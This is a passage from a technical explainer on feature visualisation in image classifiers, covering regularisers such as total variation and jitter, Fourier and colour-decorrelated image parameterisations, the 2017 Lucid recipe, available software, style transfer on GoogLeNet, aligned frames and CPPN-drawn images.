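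Training may matter as much as architecture. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2015), in *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images*, observe that a classifier's behaviour is largely unspecified outside the natural images used to train it. Training does not penalise a fur detector for responding to a speckle pattern that never occurs in a photograph. Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, found that the features of networks trained to resist adversarial changes can be visualised directly. Such training changes the weights but can leave every stride and pooling layer in place, so architecture alone cannot easily explain the result. This is stronger evidence than visual resemblance that the noise is related to adversarial perturbations.

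### From no constraint to dataset examples

Since the noise raises the activation, a better optimiser will not remove it. Some further condition has to rule it out. *Feature Visualization* arranges the possible conditions on a spectrum:

| Constraint | What it favours | Characteristic risk |
|---|---|---|
| None | Anything that raises the activation | Noise unlike any real input |
| Frequency penalisation | Smooth images | Loss of real edges and fine texture |
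| Transformation robustness | Patterns that still work when moved | Some artefacts survive |
| Learned prior | Images that a trained model finds plausible | Content that comes from the prior |
| Dataset examples | Real photographs only | Objects that merely accompany the cause |

Stronger constraints make the picture more realistic, but they also make it harder to tell which parts were needed to activate the unit. The simple remedies below are fairly weak constraints. They assume only that neighbouring pixels tend to be similar, or that a real pattern does not depend on its exact position.

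### Total variation

Total variation adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. For a single row of pixels $x_1, \dots, x_n$ it is

$$\mathrm{TV}(x) = \sum_i |x_{i+1} - x_i|,$$

and the optimiser maximises the activation minus $\lambda$ times this sum. The alternating row 0, 1, 0, 1 contains three jumps of 1 and scores 3. The row 0, 0, 1, 1 contains a single edge and scores 1. The penalty discourages the alternating pattern three times as much, but it also charges for the edge, which may be the outline of a real object. If $\lambda$ is too small, speckle remains, and if it is too large, the picture dissolves into flat patches of colour.

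Mahendran and Vedaldi introduced this penalty to network visualisation in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them* (2014), where they reconstructed photographs from a network's activations. They found that it could create its own artefacts, isolated "spikes" at regularly spaced pixels. Strides and pooling give some pixels more influence than others, so the optimiser pushes those pixels towards particular values. The penalty for an island of a different colour is roughly its difference from the surrounding colour times its perimeter, so a one-pixel island provides such a value with the smallest penalty.

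Their solution was to raise each difference to a power $\beta$ greater than 1:

| Pixel row | $\beta = 1$ | $\beta = 2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 0, 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 0, 0, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0, ⅓, ⅔, 1 | 1 | ⅓ |

With an exponent of $\beta = 1$, a sharp edge gets the same penalty as a ramp of three equal steps between the same two values. With $\beta = 2$, the ramp gets a third of the edge's penalty, so the optimiser spreads changes over several pixels. In the paper's reconstructions, $\beta = 1.5$ and $\beta = 2$ removed the spikes but gave blurrier images than $\beta = 1$.

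The standard version also causes a numerical problem in flat regions, because its derivative in two dimensions involves dividing by the size of the local brightness change, which is zero there. Programs therefore add a small constant to the divisor or use a specialised solver, as Baust, Ludwig and colleagues (2018) explain in *Understanding Regularization to Visualize Convolutional Neural Networks*.

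### Blurring and bilateral filtering

Another remedy is to blur the image slightly after every step. This looks like a crude repair, but it amounts to a penalty that grows with frequency. Let $c$ be the strength of one wave in the image and $k$ the fraction of it that survives a blur, so that blurring changes $c$ to $kc$. Now suppose that the objective instead contains the penalty $\tfrac{1}{2}\lambda c^2$. Its gradient is $\lambda c$, and a step of size $\epsilon$ against it changes $c$ to $(1-\epsilon\lambda)c$. The two operations shrink the wave equally when

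$$\lambda = \frac{1-k}{\epsilon}.$$

The less of a wave the blur keeps, the heavier the equivalent penalty. For example, consider a blur that gives each pixel half its own value plus a quarter of each neighbour's. It keeps a fraction $k = \cos^2(\pi/p)$ of a wave that repeats every $p$ pixels:

| Wave repeats every | Kept after one blur | Equivalent penalty, $\epsilon\lambda$ | Kept after ten blurs |
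|---|---|---|---|
| 2 pixels | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 pixels | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.001 |
| 8 pixels | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.21 |
| 16 pixels | 0.96 | 0.04 | 0.68 |
| 32 pixels | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.91 |

A single blur turns a long row of alternating zeros and ones into a uniform grey but barely changes broad shapes. For longer waves, halving the repeat length makes the blur weaken the pattern about four times as much. A penalty on *squared* differences between neighbouring pixels behaves the same way, and Baust and colleagues treat repeated Gaussian blurring as a convenient way to apply that penalty.

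The drawback of blurring is over-smoothing, which leaves soft outlines and little texture. One blur turns the edge 0, 0, 1, 1 into 0, 0.25, 0.75, 1, and later blurs widen it unless the gradient keeps sharpening it. Baust and colleagues tried a Sobolev filter, which suppresses high frequencies less steeply than a Gaussian, and it gave crisper details on VGG19's "king crab" class. Some researchers blur only the gradient, a form of preconditioning that lets fine detail build up if the gradient keeps adding it.

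A bilateral filter smooths an image while largely preserving its edges. It replaces each pixel with an average of its neighbours, giving little weight to those whose colour differs greatly, so pixels on the dark side of an outline mix mainly with other dark pixels. The user has to choose how large a colour difference counts as an edge, and the filter preserves strong noise as well as real edges. If the cut-off is well below 1, an edge with pixel values 0, 0, 1, 1 survives almost unchanged, but so does noise with values 0, 1, 0, 1. The filter therefore works best when it removes speckle early, before the speckle has gained much contrast. *Feature Visualization* describes bilateral filtering as only a slight improvement on blurring.

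The best choice of smoother also depends on the network. Baust and colleagues reconstructed 1,000 photographs from the activations of one network and counted how often a second network classified the results correctly. For reconstructions from VGG19, it was correct for 44.0% with total variation and 13.8% when they smoothed both the image and the gradient with Sobolev filters. For reconstructions from DenseNet121, a deeper network, the double smoothing did better, with 10.4% against 5.9% for total variation. The test covered reconstruction rather than the visualisation of units, but it suggests that settings that work for one network may not work for another.

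### Transformation robustness

Smoothing penalises fine detail whether or not the unit needs it. Transformation robustness instead penalises detail that works only in one exact position. Before each step, the program shifts, rotates or rescales the image at random, and then computes the gradient as usual. If $T$ stands for the random transformation, the optimiser is in effect maximising the average

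$$\mathbb{E}_T\big[a(T(x))\big],$$

although it tries only one transformation per step. Suppose that a speckle pattern gives an activation of 10 at one of four possible offsets and 0 at the others, while a patch of fur gives 6 at all four. Without shifts the speckle wins by 10 to 6, and with them it loses by 2.5 to 6.

Random shifts, known as jitter, also even out the checkerboard. If the strides produce a gradient of 2, 0, 2, 0 along a row of pixels, shifting the image by one pixel produces 0, 2, 0, 2, and the average of the two is 1 everywhere. The shifts must be large enough to do this. The layers below GoogLeNet's mixed4a shrink the grid by a factor of 16, so a one-pixel shift can do little to smooth unevenness that repeats every 16 pixels.

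Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert found that even small transformations were very effective, especially when combined with a penalty on high frequencies. For the "tree frog" output of AlexNet, Mahendran and Vedaldi obtained larger and crisper structures with jitter, whereas blurring would have softened them. Baust and colleagues saw no significant further gain from jitter and multiple image scales when they were already smoothing the image at every step, perhaps because the smoothing had removed most of the noise.

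The method can also hide real properties of a unit. For a curve detector, random rotations over a wide range favour an image that compromises between orientations instead of the curve the unit prefers. Limiting the rotations to small angles avoids most of this distortion. The method does not remove artefacts broad enough to survive small movements, or patterns that fool the network at every position.

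Researchers still combine these remedies. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues used random rotation, scaling and cropping to visualise their labelled directions, because plain optimisation often produced high-frequency artefacts. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) visualises features of diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. It uses four of the classical techniques, including total variation, which it applies to a compressed version of the image that keeps much of the spatial layout.

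## Parameterising the image by frequency and colour

One can change which numbers the optimiser adjusts instead of penalising noise or shifting the image. An image is usually stored as red, green and blue values at each pixel, but it can also be described by the strengths of the waves that add up to it, with brightness and colour contrasts in place of the three colours. The numbers the optimiser adjusts, together with the rule that turns them into pixels, are the image parameterisation. The contributors' notes in *Feature Visualization* call the work on this probably the article's biggest technical contribution. Mordvintsev had earlier found that balancing the frequencies in the gradient radically changed the pictures. Olah then recognised that this amounts to gradient ascent with adaptive step sizes in a different set of coordinates.

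### Same objective, different steps

The choice of parameters may seem irrelevant, because the same image gets the same activation however a program stores it. Gradient ascent, however, depends on the coordinates. Let $x$ be the list of pixel values, $\theta$ the list of parameters, and let a fixed matrix $A$ turn one into the other, so that $x = A\theta$. Let $g$ be the gradient of the activation with respect to the pixels. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to the parameters is $A^\top g$. A step of size $\epsilon$ changes $\theta$ by $\epsilon A^\top g$, and therefore changes the image by

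$$\Delta x = A\,(\epsilon A^\top g) = \epsilon\, A A^\top g.$$

Ordinary gradient ascent on pixels changes the image by $\epsilon g$. The new parameters multiply this step by $AA^\top$, which stretches it in some directions and shrinks it in others. In optimisation, such a matrix is called a preconditioner and is usually applied directly to the gradient, which *Differentiable Image Parameterizations* points out is equivalent to changing the parameters. If the rule from parameters to pixels is nonlinear, the same formula holds for small steps, with the rule's matrix of derivatives in place of $A$.

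The activation still rises with a small enough step, because its rate of increase, $g^\top AA^\top g$, is the squared length of $A^\top g$ and cannot be negative. If $A$ is invertible, $A^\top g$ is zero only where $g$ is zero, so the peaks stay where they were. Only the optimiser's route and its speed along different parts of that route change.

Blurring the gradient works this way. The small blur in the earlier example keeps 85% of a wave that repeats every 8 pixels, so the optimiser builds up that wave at 85% of the speed it would without the blur. The blur removes a 2-pixel wave completely, so its matrix is not invertible, and the optimiser can never add a 2-pixel pattern that the starting image lacks.

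### Two neighbouring pixels

*Feature Visualization* recommends a parameterisation in which photographs are decorrelated and whitened, meaning that the parameters do not vary together across photographs and all vary by the same amount. Pixel values are strongly correlated, since a pixel is usually about as bright as its neighbour.

Suppose that two neighbouring pixels each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.9. Their covariance matrix is

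$$C = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.9 \\ 0.9 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Its eigenvectors are $(1,1)$, in which both pixels brighten together, and $(1,-1)$, in which one brightens and the other darkens. The eigenvalues are 1.9 and 0.1, so photographs vary 19 times as much along the first direction as along the second. To whiten the pair, we need a square root of $C$, meaning a matrix with $AA^\top = C$. One such matrix gives

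$$x_1 = 0.97\,\theta_1 + 0.22\,\theta_2, \qquad x_2 = 0.97\,\theta_1 - 0.22\,\theta_2.$$

Here $\theta_1$ sets the average of the two pixels and $\theta_2$ sets how far each lies from that average. The coefficients are $\sqrt{1.9/2}$ and $\sqrt{0.1/2}$.

Suppose that the gradient is $(1, 0)$, so that only the first pixel affects the activation. This gradient is half of $(1,1)$ plus half of $(1,-1)$, so it contains the two eigenvectors in equal amounts. Gradient ascent on the pixels changes only the first pixel. Gradient ascent on the new parameters changes the image in proportion to $Cg = (1, 0.9)$, so the second pixel brightens almost as much as the first. The average rises by 0.95, which is 19 times the 0.05 change in each pixel's distance from the average, even though the gradient contains both eigenvectors equally.

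Adam, the optimiser used in the 2017 article, weakens this preference. It keeps running averages of each parameter's gradient and squared gradient, and divides the first by the square root of the second. A parameter with a steady gradient therefore moves by about the learning rate at each step, whatever the gradient's size. In plain gradient ascent, the factor $\sqrt{1.9}$ enters twice, once when $A^\top$ converts the pixel gradient into a parameter gradient and again when $A$ converts the parameter step into pixels. Adam's division cancels the first occurrence but not the second. It has the same effect on $\sqrt{0.1}$, so the ratio of speeds falls from 19 to $\sqrt{19}$, or about 4.4.

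Adam also makes the choice of parameters more important, because it favours noise when it works directly on pixels. Its first step moves every pixel by the same amount, up or down according to the sign of the gradient. This is also the steepest direction if one measures the size of a step by its largest change to any single pixel, a measure called the $L^\infty$ distance. *Feature Visualization* compares steepest directions under several notions of distance and finds that $L^\infty$ increases high frequencies while the decorrelated space reduces them. The two pixels show the same contrast if the gradient is $(0.9, -0.1)$:

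| Step rule | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Average | Distance from average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent on pixels | 0.90 | −0.10 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Sign of the gradient ($L^\infty$) | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Gradient ascent on decorrelated parameters | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.05 |
| Adam's first step on decorrelated parameters | 1.20 | 0.75 | 0.97 | 0.22 |

All four steps raise the activation at first. The second produces pure pixel-to-pixel contrast, and the last two mostly brighten both pixels.

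### Why waves decorrelate an image

An image of 128 by 128 pixels with three colours contains 49,152 numbers, so its covariance matrix would have about 2.4 billion entries. Fortunately, nobody needs to compute it if the statistics of photographs are the same everywhere, so that the correlation between a pixel and its left neighbour, for example, does not depend on where in the image they are. The covariance of two pixels then depends only on the offset $s$ between them. Call it $c(s)$, and take a single row of pixels for simplicity. Applying the covariance matrix to a wave $e^{i\omega t}$, where $t$ is the position, gives

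$$\sum_s c(s)\, e^{i\omega (t+s)} = \Big(\sum_s c(s)\, e^{i\omega s}\Big)\, e^{i\omega t}.$$

The result is the same wave multiplied by a constant, so every wave is an eigenvector of the covariance matrix. The constant is the wave's eigenvalue and measures how strongly photographs vary at that frequency. The Fourier transform rewrites an image as a sum of these waves, so it removes the correlations between positions for any function $c$. The waves then only need to be rescaled.

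As a small example, take a ring of four pixels, each with variance 1, a correlation of 0.6 with its two neighbours and 0.4 with the pixel opposite:

| Pattern around the ring | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 + 0.6 + 0.4 + 0.6 = 2.6 |
| 1, 0, −1, 0 | 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 |
| 0, 1, 0, −1 | 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 |
| 1, −1, 1, −1 | 1 − 0.6 + 0.4 − 0.6 = 0.2 |

Gradient ascent on the whitened parameters changes the overall brightness 13 times as fast as it changes the alternating pattern. Applying the same construction to a ring of two gives the average and difference of the earlier pair.

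The argument is only approximately true of photographs, because they do not wrap around at the edges and the sky is usually at the top. *Feature Visualization* also describes the Fourier coefficients as independent, but the argument implies only that they are uncorrelated. A sharp edge requires many waves to line up at one place, so the coefficients of a real photograph depend on one another through their phases, which set where each wave's crests fall. A parameterisation that only rescales frequencies contains no information about those phases. In *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with MAgnitude Constrained Optimization*, Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) later fixed the strengths of the waves and optimised only the phases.

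### Building the image

The programmer ryanholbrook (2021), in *Optimization Visualization*, adapted Lucid's code into a short program that shows each stage. An image of height $h$ and width $w$ comes about as follows:

1. Draw random Fourier coefficients from a normal distribution with mean 0 and a small standard deviation, such as 0.01. Each wave has two numbers, which together fix its strength and phase, in each of three colour channels.
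2. Multiply every coefficient by a factor that depends on the frequency $f$ of its wave, in cycles per pixel:
$$s(f) = \frac{\sqrt{wh}}{\max\!\big(f,\ 1/\max(w,h)\big)^{\alpha}}.$$
3. Apply the inverse Fourier transform, which adds up the waves and gives three values at each pixel.
4. Multiply these three values by a 3×3 matrix that converts decorrelated colours into red, green and blue.
5. Pass each result through the sigmoid function, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, which turns any number into a valid intensity between 0 and 1.

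The optimiser changes only the coefficients from step 1. A 128 by 128 image has 49,920 coefficients and 49,152 pixel values, so the parameterisation does not simplify the image by using fewer numbers.

The factor in step 2 whitens the waves. In photographs, a wave's typical strength falls roughly in proportion to its frequency, so the usual exponent, called the decay power, is $\alpha = 1$. The lower limit on $f$ prevents division by zero for uniform brightness. The factor $\sqrt{wh}$ is the same for every wave and compensates for the inverse transform's division by the number of pixels, so that the starting contrast depends little on the image's size. With $\alpha = 1$, a wave's factor is proportional to the distance at which it repeats. For equal pixel gradients, the speeds in a 128-pixel image compare as follows:

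| Wave repeats every | Speed with gradient ascent | Speed with Adam |
|---|---|---|
| 128 pixels | 4,096 | 64 |
| 32 pixels | 256 | 16 |
| 8 pixels | 16 | 4 |
| 2 pixels | 1 | 1 |

The scaling also changes the starting image. Random pixel values look like television static, while random coefficients with this scaling look like soft clouds.

Step 4 deals with colour, since the Fourier transform does not remove correlations between red, green and blue. *Feature Visualization* describes measuring these correlations in the training set and removing them with a Cholesky decomposition. The decomposition factors the covariance matrix as $C = LL^\top$, where $L$ has zeros above its diagonal. Multiplying uncorrelated values by $L$ gives them the measured correlations.

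The code takes a different square root. Contributors to *how to calculate correlation of colours in a dataset*, a question-and-answer thread from 2020 and 2021, noticed that the matrix stored in Lucid is not triangular and that its name refers to the singular value decomposition (SVD). They worked out how to reproduce it: compute the 3×3 covariance of the colours over a whole dataset, decompose it into directions $U$ and variances $S$, and multiply $U$ by the square root of $S$. One contributor reported that the stored matrix implied the same covariance that he had measured himself, up to a constant. The table compares the matrix in ryanholbrook's program, $M$, with the Cholesky factor that follows from it, $L$. Each row is one column of the matrix and gives the amount of each colour that one unit of a parameter adds:

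| Matrix and parameter | Red | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| $M$, first | 0.26 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| $M$, second | 0.09 | 0 | −0.09 |
| $M$, third | 0.02 | −0.05 | 0.03 |
| $L$, first | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| $L$, second | 0 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| $L$, third | 0 | 0 | 0.12 |

In $M$, the first parameter changes brightness, the second trades red against blue, and the third trades green against the other two. The matrix implies correlations of about 0.91 between green and each of the other channels, and 0.79 between red and blue. Since $MM^\top$ and $LL^\top$ are equal, plain gradient ascent takes the same steps with either matrix. Adam takes different steps because it evens out the step sizes across parameters, and the parameters control different colour changes in each matrix. One unit of the weakest parameter moves the colour by a distance of about 0.06 in $M$ and 0.12 in $L$, where it changes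 only blue. Brightness in $M$ changes about 3.6 times as fast as the red–blue contrast and 7.5 times as fast as the green contrast.

Before using the matrix, the program divides it by the length of its longest column. One contributor to the thread could not explain this step, and another pointed out that it only multiplies everything by a constant.

The sigmoid in step 5 affects how fast pixel intensities change as well as their range. Its slope is 0.25 at mid-grey and about 0.05 at an intensity of 0.95, so pixels become progressively harder to push towards pure black or white. The sigmoid also makes the decorrelation approximate, because the colour matrix describes intensities in finished photographs but the program applies it before the sigmoid. This makes little difference near mid-grey, where the sigmoid is almost a straight line.

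### The complete 2017 recipe

Unless they stated otherwise, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert made the pictures in their article by combining this parameterisation with transformation robustness. The full procedure is:

1. Create a random image in the colour-decorrelated Fourier parameterisation.
2. Pad the image by 16 pixels.
3. Shift it at random by up to 16 pixels.
4. Rescale it by a factor drawn from 0.95, 0.975, 1, 1.025 and 1.05.
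5. Rotate it by a whole number of degrees drawn from −5 to 5.
6. Shift it again, by up to 8 pixels.
7. Crop the padding.
8. Run the result through the network, compute the objective, and backpropagate through every stage to the Fourier coefficients.
9. Update the coefficients with Adam at a learning rate of 0.05.
10. Return to step 2 with new random choices, and stop after 2,560 steps.

The padding prevents artefacts at the edges. The first shift is large enough to cover the 16-pixel period of the uneven gradient in mixed4a, and the rotations are small enough to leave a unit's preferred orientation recognisable.

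When a picture goes wrong, its appearance often suggests which part of the procedure to check:

| Symptom | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Fine speckle over the whole picture | Optimiser works on pixels, or high frequencies move too fast | Use the Fourier parameterisation, or raise the decay power |
| Regular checkerboard | Uneven gradients from strides and pooling | Random shifts at least as large as the period |
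| Soft clouds with little detail | High frequencies move too slowly | Lower the decay power, or run more steps |
| Strong, unlikely colour contrasts | Red, green and blue vary separately | Decorrelate the colours |
| Odd patterns along the border | The optimiser exploits the image's edge | Pad before the transformations and crop afterwards |
| Image does not change at all | A rectifier has set the unit to zero, so there is no gradient | Maximise the value before the rectifier |
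| Poor pictures from every unit of a newly imported network | Wrong range of pixel values or wrong input size | Match the network's own preprocessing |

Programs that offer "the Fourier method" do not all use this recipe. ryanholbrook's default is 500 steps on an image of 150 pixels, with one set of small random shifts, scalings and rotations. Horama, a newer library, uses 1,000 steps at a learning rate of 1.0 on an image of 1,000 pixels, and shows the network six random crops at each step. It sets the decay power to 1.5 instead of 1, which with Adam would raise the ratio between the speeds of the fastest and slowest waves in the table from 64 to 512. The decay has a significant effect on the pictures, according to Horama's documentation, so a comparison between two networks or methods means little unless both use the same decay power.

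### Software in 2026

Nobody maintains Lucid, the original library, any longer. Its repository last changed on 6 February 2023 and is now archived and read-only. Version 0.3.10, which added the CLIP model, came out on 19 March 2021. Lucid does not support TensorFlow 2, the 2019 version of Google's machine-learning framework, so running it now means installing obsolete software.

Lucid's closest successor is Lucent, which Lim Swee Kiat adapted from it for PyTorch and Tom Lieberum later developed further. By default, Lucent uses the Fourier parameterisation with decorrelated colours, a starting standard deviation of 0.01 and a decay power of 1. The latest packaged version listed on the Python package index piwheels, under *torch-lucent*, dates from 1 May 2021. The documentation describes Lucent as under active development, but the newer code is in the repository, and the *Installation* guide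 warns that the packaged version may lack some functions.

Xplique, a broader toolkit for explaining networks, offers Fourier preconditioning, but only for TensorFlow models. Its developers recommend TensorFlow 2.15 or earlier because some functions may fail with the later Keras 3 interface, and say they are working on a fix. Horama, a self-described personal toolbox for experiments, works with PyTorch. Its version 0.3.0 dates from April 2025 or later, because it was packaged with Python 3.13.3, which came out that month.

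For a new project in 2026, the choice is between Lucent, Xplique and Horama, and how well each is maintained is uncertain. Horama's developers describe Xplique as maintained and recommend Lucent to anyone who wants code faithful to the Distill work. That recommendation concerns the method. The model is worth checking separately because Gorton found that Lucent's copy of InceptionV1 differed from the original network.

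### Faster ascent or different peaks

Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert thought the new parameterisation produced much better pictures, and produced them faster, although they acknowledged that the many adjustable settings make a fair comparison difficult. They could not tell whether the preconditioner only speeds up the ascent, in which case a longer run on pixels would end at the same picture, or also changes which peak the optimiser reaches.

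They observed that ordinary gradient ascent on pixels seems to keep improving as the number of steps grows exponentially. Such a run has not converged and is just moving very slowly, which suggests that the preconditioner only speeds up the optimisation. But they also observed that the preconditioner seems to reduce high-frequency patterns even with every other regulariser switched off, which suggests that it changes the result.

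Neither observation is conclusive. A slow run that keeps improving may still be heading for a different peak. A preconditioner that only changed speeds would also leave less noise in a picture after a fixed number of steps. According to the table of speeds for a 128-pixel image, a 2-pixel wave can change only as much in 2,560 steps of Adam as the broadest wave can in 40. The run may simply have stopped before the noise had time to grow.

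It is at least possible for a preconditioner to change the destination. When an objective has several peaks, each has a basin of attraction, the set of starting points from which the optimiser reaches it. *Differentiable Image Parameterizations* lists changes in the size of these basins among the reasons why parameterisation matters. The two pixels again provide an example. Measure brightness relative to mid-grey, let $m$ be the average of the pixels and $d$ each pixel's distance from it, and take the invented objective

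$$f(m,d) = \tfrac12\,(m^2+d^2) - m^2d^2 - \tfrac14\,(m^4+d^4).$$

It has four peaks, all with the value ¼. At $(m,d) = (1,0)$ and $(-1,0)$ the two pixels match, and at $(0,1)$ and $(0,-1)$ they are opposites. The gradient is

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial m} = m\,(1 - m^2 - 2d^2), \qquad \frac{\partial f}{\partial d} = d\,(1 - d^2 - 2m^2).$$

If the optimiser starts at $m = 0.1$ and $d = 0.2$ and takes small steps with equal speeds for both, $d$ stays larger than $m$. Once $d$ is large enough, the term $-2d^2$ makes $m$ shrink, and the optimiser arrives at $(0,1)$, the pair of opposite pixels. If $m$ instead moves 19 times as fast as $d$, it approaches its maximum while $d$ has barely changed. The term $-2m^2$ then makes $d$ shrink, and the optimiser arrives at $(1,0)$. The two runs differ only in these speeds, with the same objective, starting image and peak height.

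An experiment could test whether this happens in GoogLeNet. One could optimise a picture fully in the Fourier parameterisation, then switch to pixels and continue without any other regulariser. If the picture stayed clean, it would be close to a peak that the preconditioner had helped to find. If speckle grew, the picture had not reached a peak and the preconditioner had only delayed the noise. A second experiment would start both parameterisations from the same image, since the usual recipe begins with clouds in one case and static in the other, and that difference alone could lead to different peaks.

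Under either explanation, the parameterisation biases the image towards broad shapes before the network has any influence, so a smooth picture is not evidence that the unit responds most strongly to smooth patterns. The picture of a unit that detects fine texture will show that texture only if the run is long enough or the decay power is low enough.

### Style transfer beyond VGG

Style transfer is a second test of the parameterisation, with a different objective. It optimises an image to combine the content of one image, such as a photograph of a building, with the style of another, such as a painting. The content objective compares activations position by position, which keeps the building in place. The style objective ignores position, for instance by comparing the Gram matrices used in the diversity term.

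For years, people used the VGG family of networks almost exclusively for this, because other networks gave consistently poor results. *Differentiable Image Parameterizations* reports two existing explanations. One is that VGG is large, so it may retain information that other classifiers discard. The second is that other networks shrink their grids more aggressively and may lose information about where things are. The article also suggests that checkerboard patterns in the gradients of most modern networks may make the image harder to optimise.

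Mordvintsev, Pezzotti and colleagues kept the usual style-transfer objective but optimised scaled Fourier coefficients with decorrelated colours instead of pixels. This gave attractive results on GoogLeNet, which had not otherwise produced them. Their example takes style from five layers between the second convolution and mixed4c, and content from mixed3b. With pixels, the result still combined features of both source images, but optimisation was much harder, and checkerboard patterns appeared when random transformations were not used.

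The result suggests that the two older explanations are incomplete. Changing the image's parameters cannot restore information that GoogLeNet discards or make its grids shrink more slowly. If the same network gives poor images with one set of parameters and good ones with another, it must retain enough information to produce the good ones, and at least part of the difficulty lay in the optimisation.

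The evidence that checkerboards are the specific cause is weaker. A better-conditioned search could help with any difficult optimisation. Muzellec and colleagues later found that VGG16's gradients also gain high frequencies at its pooling layers, so VGG has some of the same problem, even though it has no strided convolutions to add a regular grid. The new implementation also uses random transformations, which not every implementation of style transfer includes, so its results are harder to compare with other people's failures. The researchers judged the results by eye, as with the 2017 feature visualisations.

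## Parameterising aligned frames, transparent images and 3D textures

The 2017 recipe optimises Fourier coefficients, but according to *Differentiable Image Parameterizations*, the optimiser can adjust the inputs of any differentiable process that produces an image, such as a small neural network, a rule for blending two pictures or a program that renders a 3D scene. Backpropagation continues from the image through that process to its inputs.

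The article gives four reasons why the choice of parameters affects the result:

| Reason | What the parameters change | Case |
|---|---|---|
| Easier optimisation | How fast the image moves in different directions | Scaled Fourier coefficients, including style transfer on GoogLeNet |
| Basins of attraction | Which of several solutions the optimiser reaches | Frames that share some of their parameters |
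| Added constraints | Which images are possible at all | Pattern-producing networks and brushstrokes |
| Optimising another object | What kind of thing the optimiser works on | Transparent images and 3D textures |

A transparent image or a 3D object has more degrees of freedom than one ordinary picture, so the program renders a different picture of it at each step, for example from a new camera angle.

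### Aligned frames

A sequence of pictures that moves gradually from one channel to another can show how the two interact. If each frame starts from its own noise, however, eyes and other landmarks appear in different places, and these differences in layout hide the ones that come from the changing objective. To reduce them, Mordvintsev, Pezzotti and colleagues built each frame $P^i$ from a part of its own and a part common to all frames:

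$$P^i = \sigma\big(P^i_{\text{unique}} + P_{\text{shared}}\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid. The shared part usually has a lower resolution, so it influences the broad layout and leaves the details to each frame. Because the unique part has full resolution, unaligned frames are still possible, but aligned ones become easier to reach.

The article illustrates this with two numbers, $x$ and $y$, each optimised to minimise $L(z) = (z^2-1)^2$, which has two equally good minima, at 1 and −1. If $x$ and $y$ start at random and are optimised independently, they are as likely to end at opposite minima as at the same one.

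Now write $x = a + s$ and $y = b + s$, where $s$ is shared. Near zero, the slope of $L$ is about $-4z$, so gradient descent moves $a$ at a rate of $4x$ and $b$ at a rate of $4y$. It moves $s$ at a rate of $4x + 4y$, since $s$ affects both numbers. Adding these rates gives

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = 8x + 4y, \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = 4x + 8y,$$

and therefore

$$\frac{d(x+y)}{dt} = 12\,(x+y), \qquad \frac{d(x-y)}{dt} = 4\,(x-y).$$

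Without the shared part, both rates would be 4. If $x$ starts at 0.1 and $y$ at −0.05 and they move independently, they end at 1 and −1. With the shared part, their sum starts at 0.05 and their difference at 0.15, but the sum grows faster and reaches the difference when both are about 0.26. $y$ then crosses zero, and both $x$ and $y$ settle at 1. Solutions with opposite signs still exist, since a start at exactly 0.1 and −0.1 has a sum of zero and leads to 1 and −1, but far fewer starting points lead there. The shared part also makes $x$ and $y$ more likely to start with the same sign. If $a$, $b$ and $s$ are independent draws from the same normal distribution centred on zero, this happens two-thirds of the time.

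Aligned frames make it easier to see which changes follow from the shift in the objective. They are weaker evidence that the network represents two patterns as related. If a swirl in one frame becomes an eye in the next, the shared layout may be the only reason they occupy the same place. For the published animation, the objective also included a penalty on differences between neighbouring frames, which accounts for part of the animation's smoothness. Repeating the optimisation from different initial noise would show which mixtures of patterns recur. Aligned frames do not seem to have become a regular tool in later interpretability research.

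### Images drawn by a small network

A compositional pattern-producing network (CPPN) is a small neural network that takes the coordinates of a point and returns its colour. Running it at every point of a grid produces an image, and a finer grid produces a larger image. The optimiser adjusts the CPPN's weights and biases, so the gradient passes from the classifier to the image and then through the CPPN.

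Researchers originally evolved CPPNs instead of training them. On the website Picbreeder, for example, visitors bred images by choosing which CPPNs would reproduce. *Convolution by Evolution* (2016) combined evolution with gradient-based training, and the 2018 article trained CPPNs with gradients from a feature-visualisation objective.

*Fourier-CPPNs for Image Synthesis* (Tesfaldet, Snelgrove and Vazquez, 2019) describes the CPPN in that article as having eight layers of 24 filters. Each layer outputs the arctangent of its result and the square of that arctangent. The CPPN has 8,451 weights and biases, while a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 values, so the CPPN cannot reproduce most images exactly. Its functions are also smooth, which tends to give neighbouring pixels similar colours.

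*Differentiable Image Parameterizations* reports that deeper CPPNs produce finer detail. A simplified one-dimensional example shows how depth can do this. If each layer computes $f(x) = 1 - 2|x|$ for $x$ between −1 and 1, one layer gives a single peak. A second layer folds the output of the first and gives two peaks, a third gives four, and eight layers give 128 peaks with only 16 parameters. Units within a single layer add only one fold each, so the same pattern would need 255 units.

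In practice, CPPN images are often too smooth. Tesfaldet and colleagues had the CPPN reproduce photographs of textures and measured the error in the activations of VGG-19. On one honeycomb, it failed to draw the edges in a whole patch. They then changed the last layer to produce a 10 by 10 set of local wave coefficients for each pixel instead of a colour. The average error fell by about a third, from 160,000 to 107,000, but some uniform regions filled with a tile that repeated every ten pixels. Enlarging a CPPN image produces smooth outlines, as with vector graphics, but adds no detail, so they also qualify the claim that these images have infinite resolution.

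A CPPN picture can therefore show a pattern that activates a unit, but a lack of texture is weak evidence about what the unit prefers. The glowing curves, which the 2018 article compares to paintings made with beams of light, come largely from the CPPN. The article also morphs one picture into another by gradually changing the CPPN's weights. This is purely artistic, because the intermediate pictures have no optimisation objective, whereas every aligned frame has its own.

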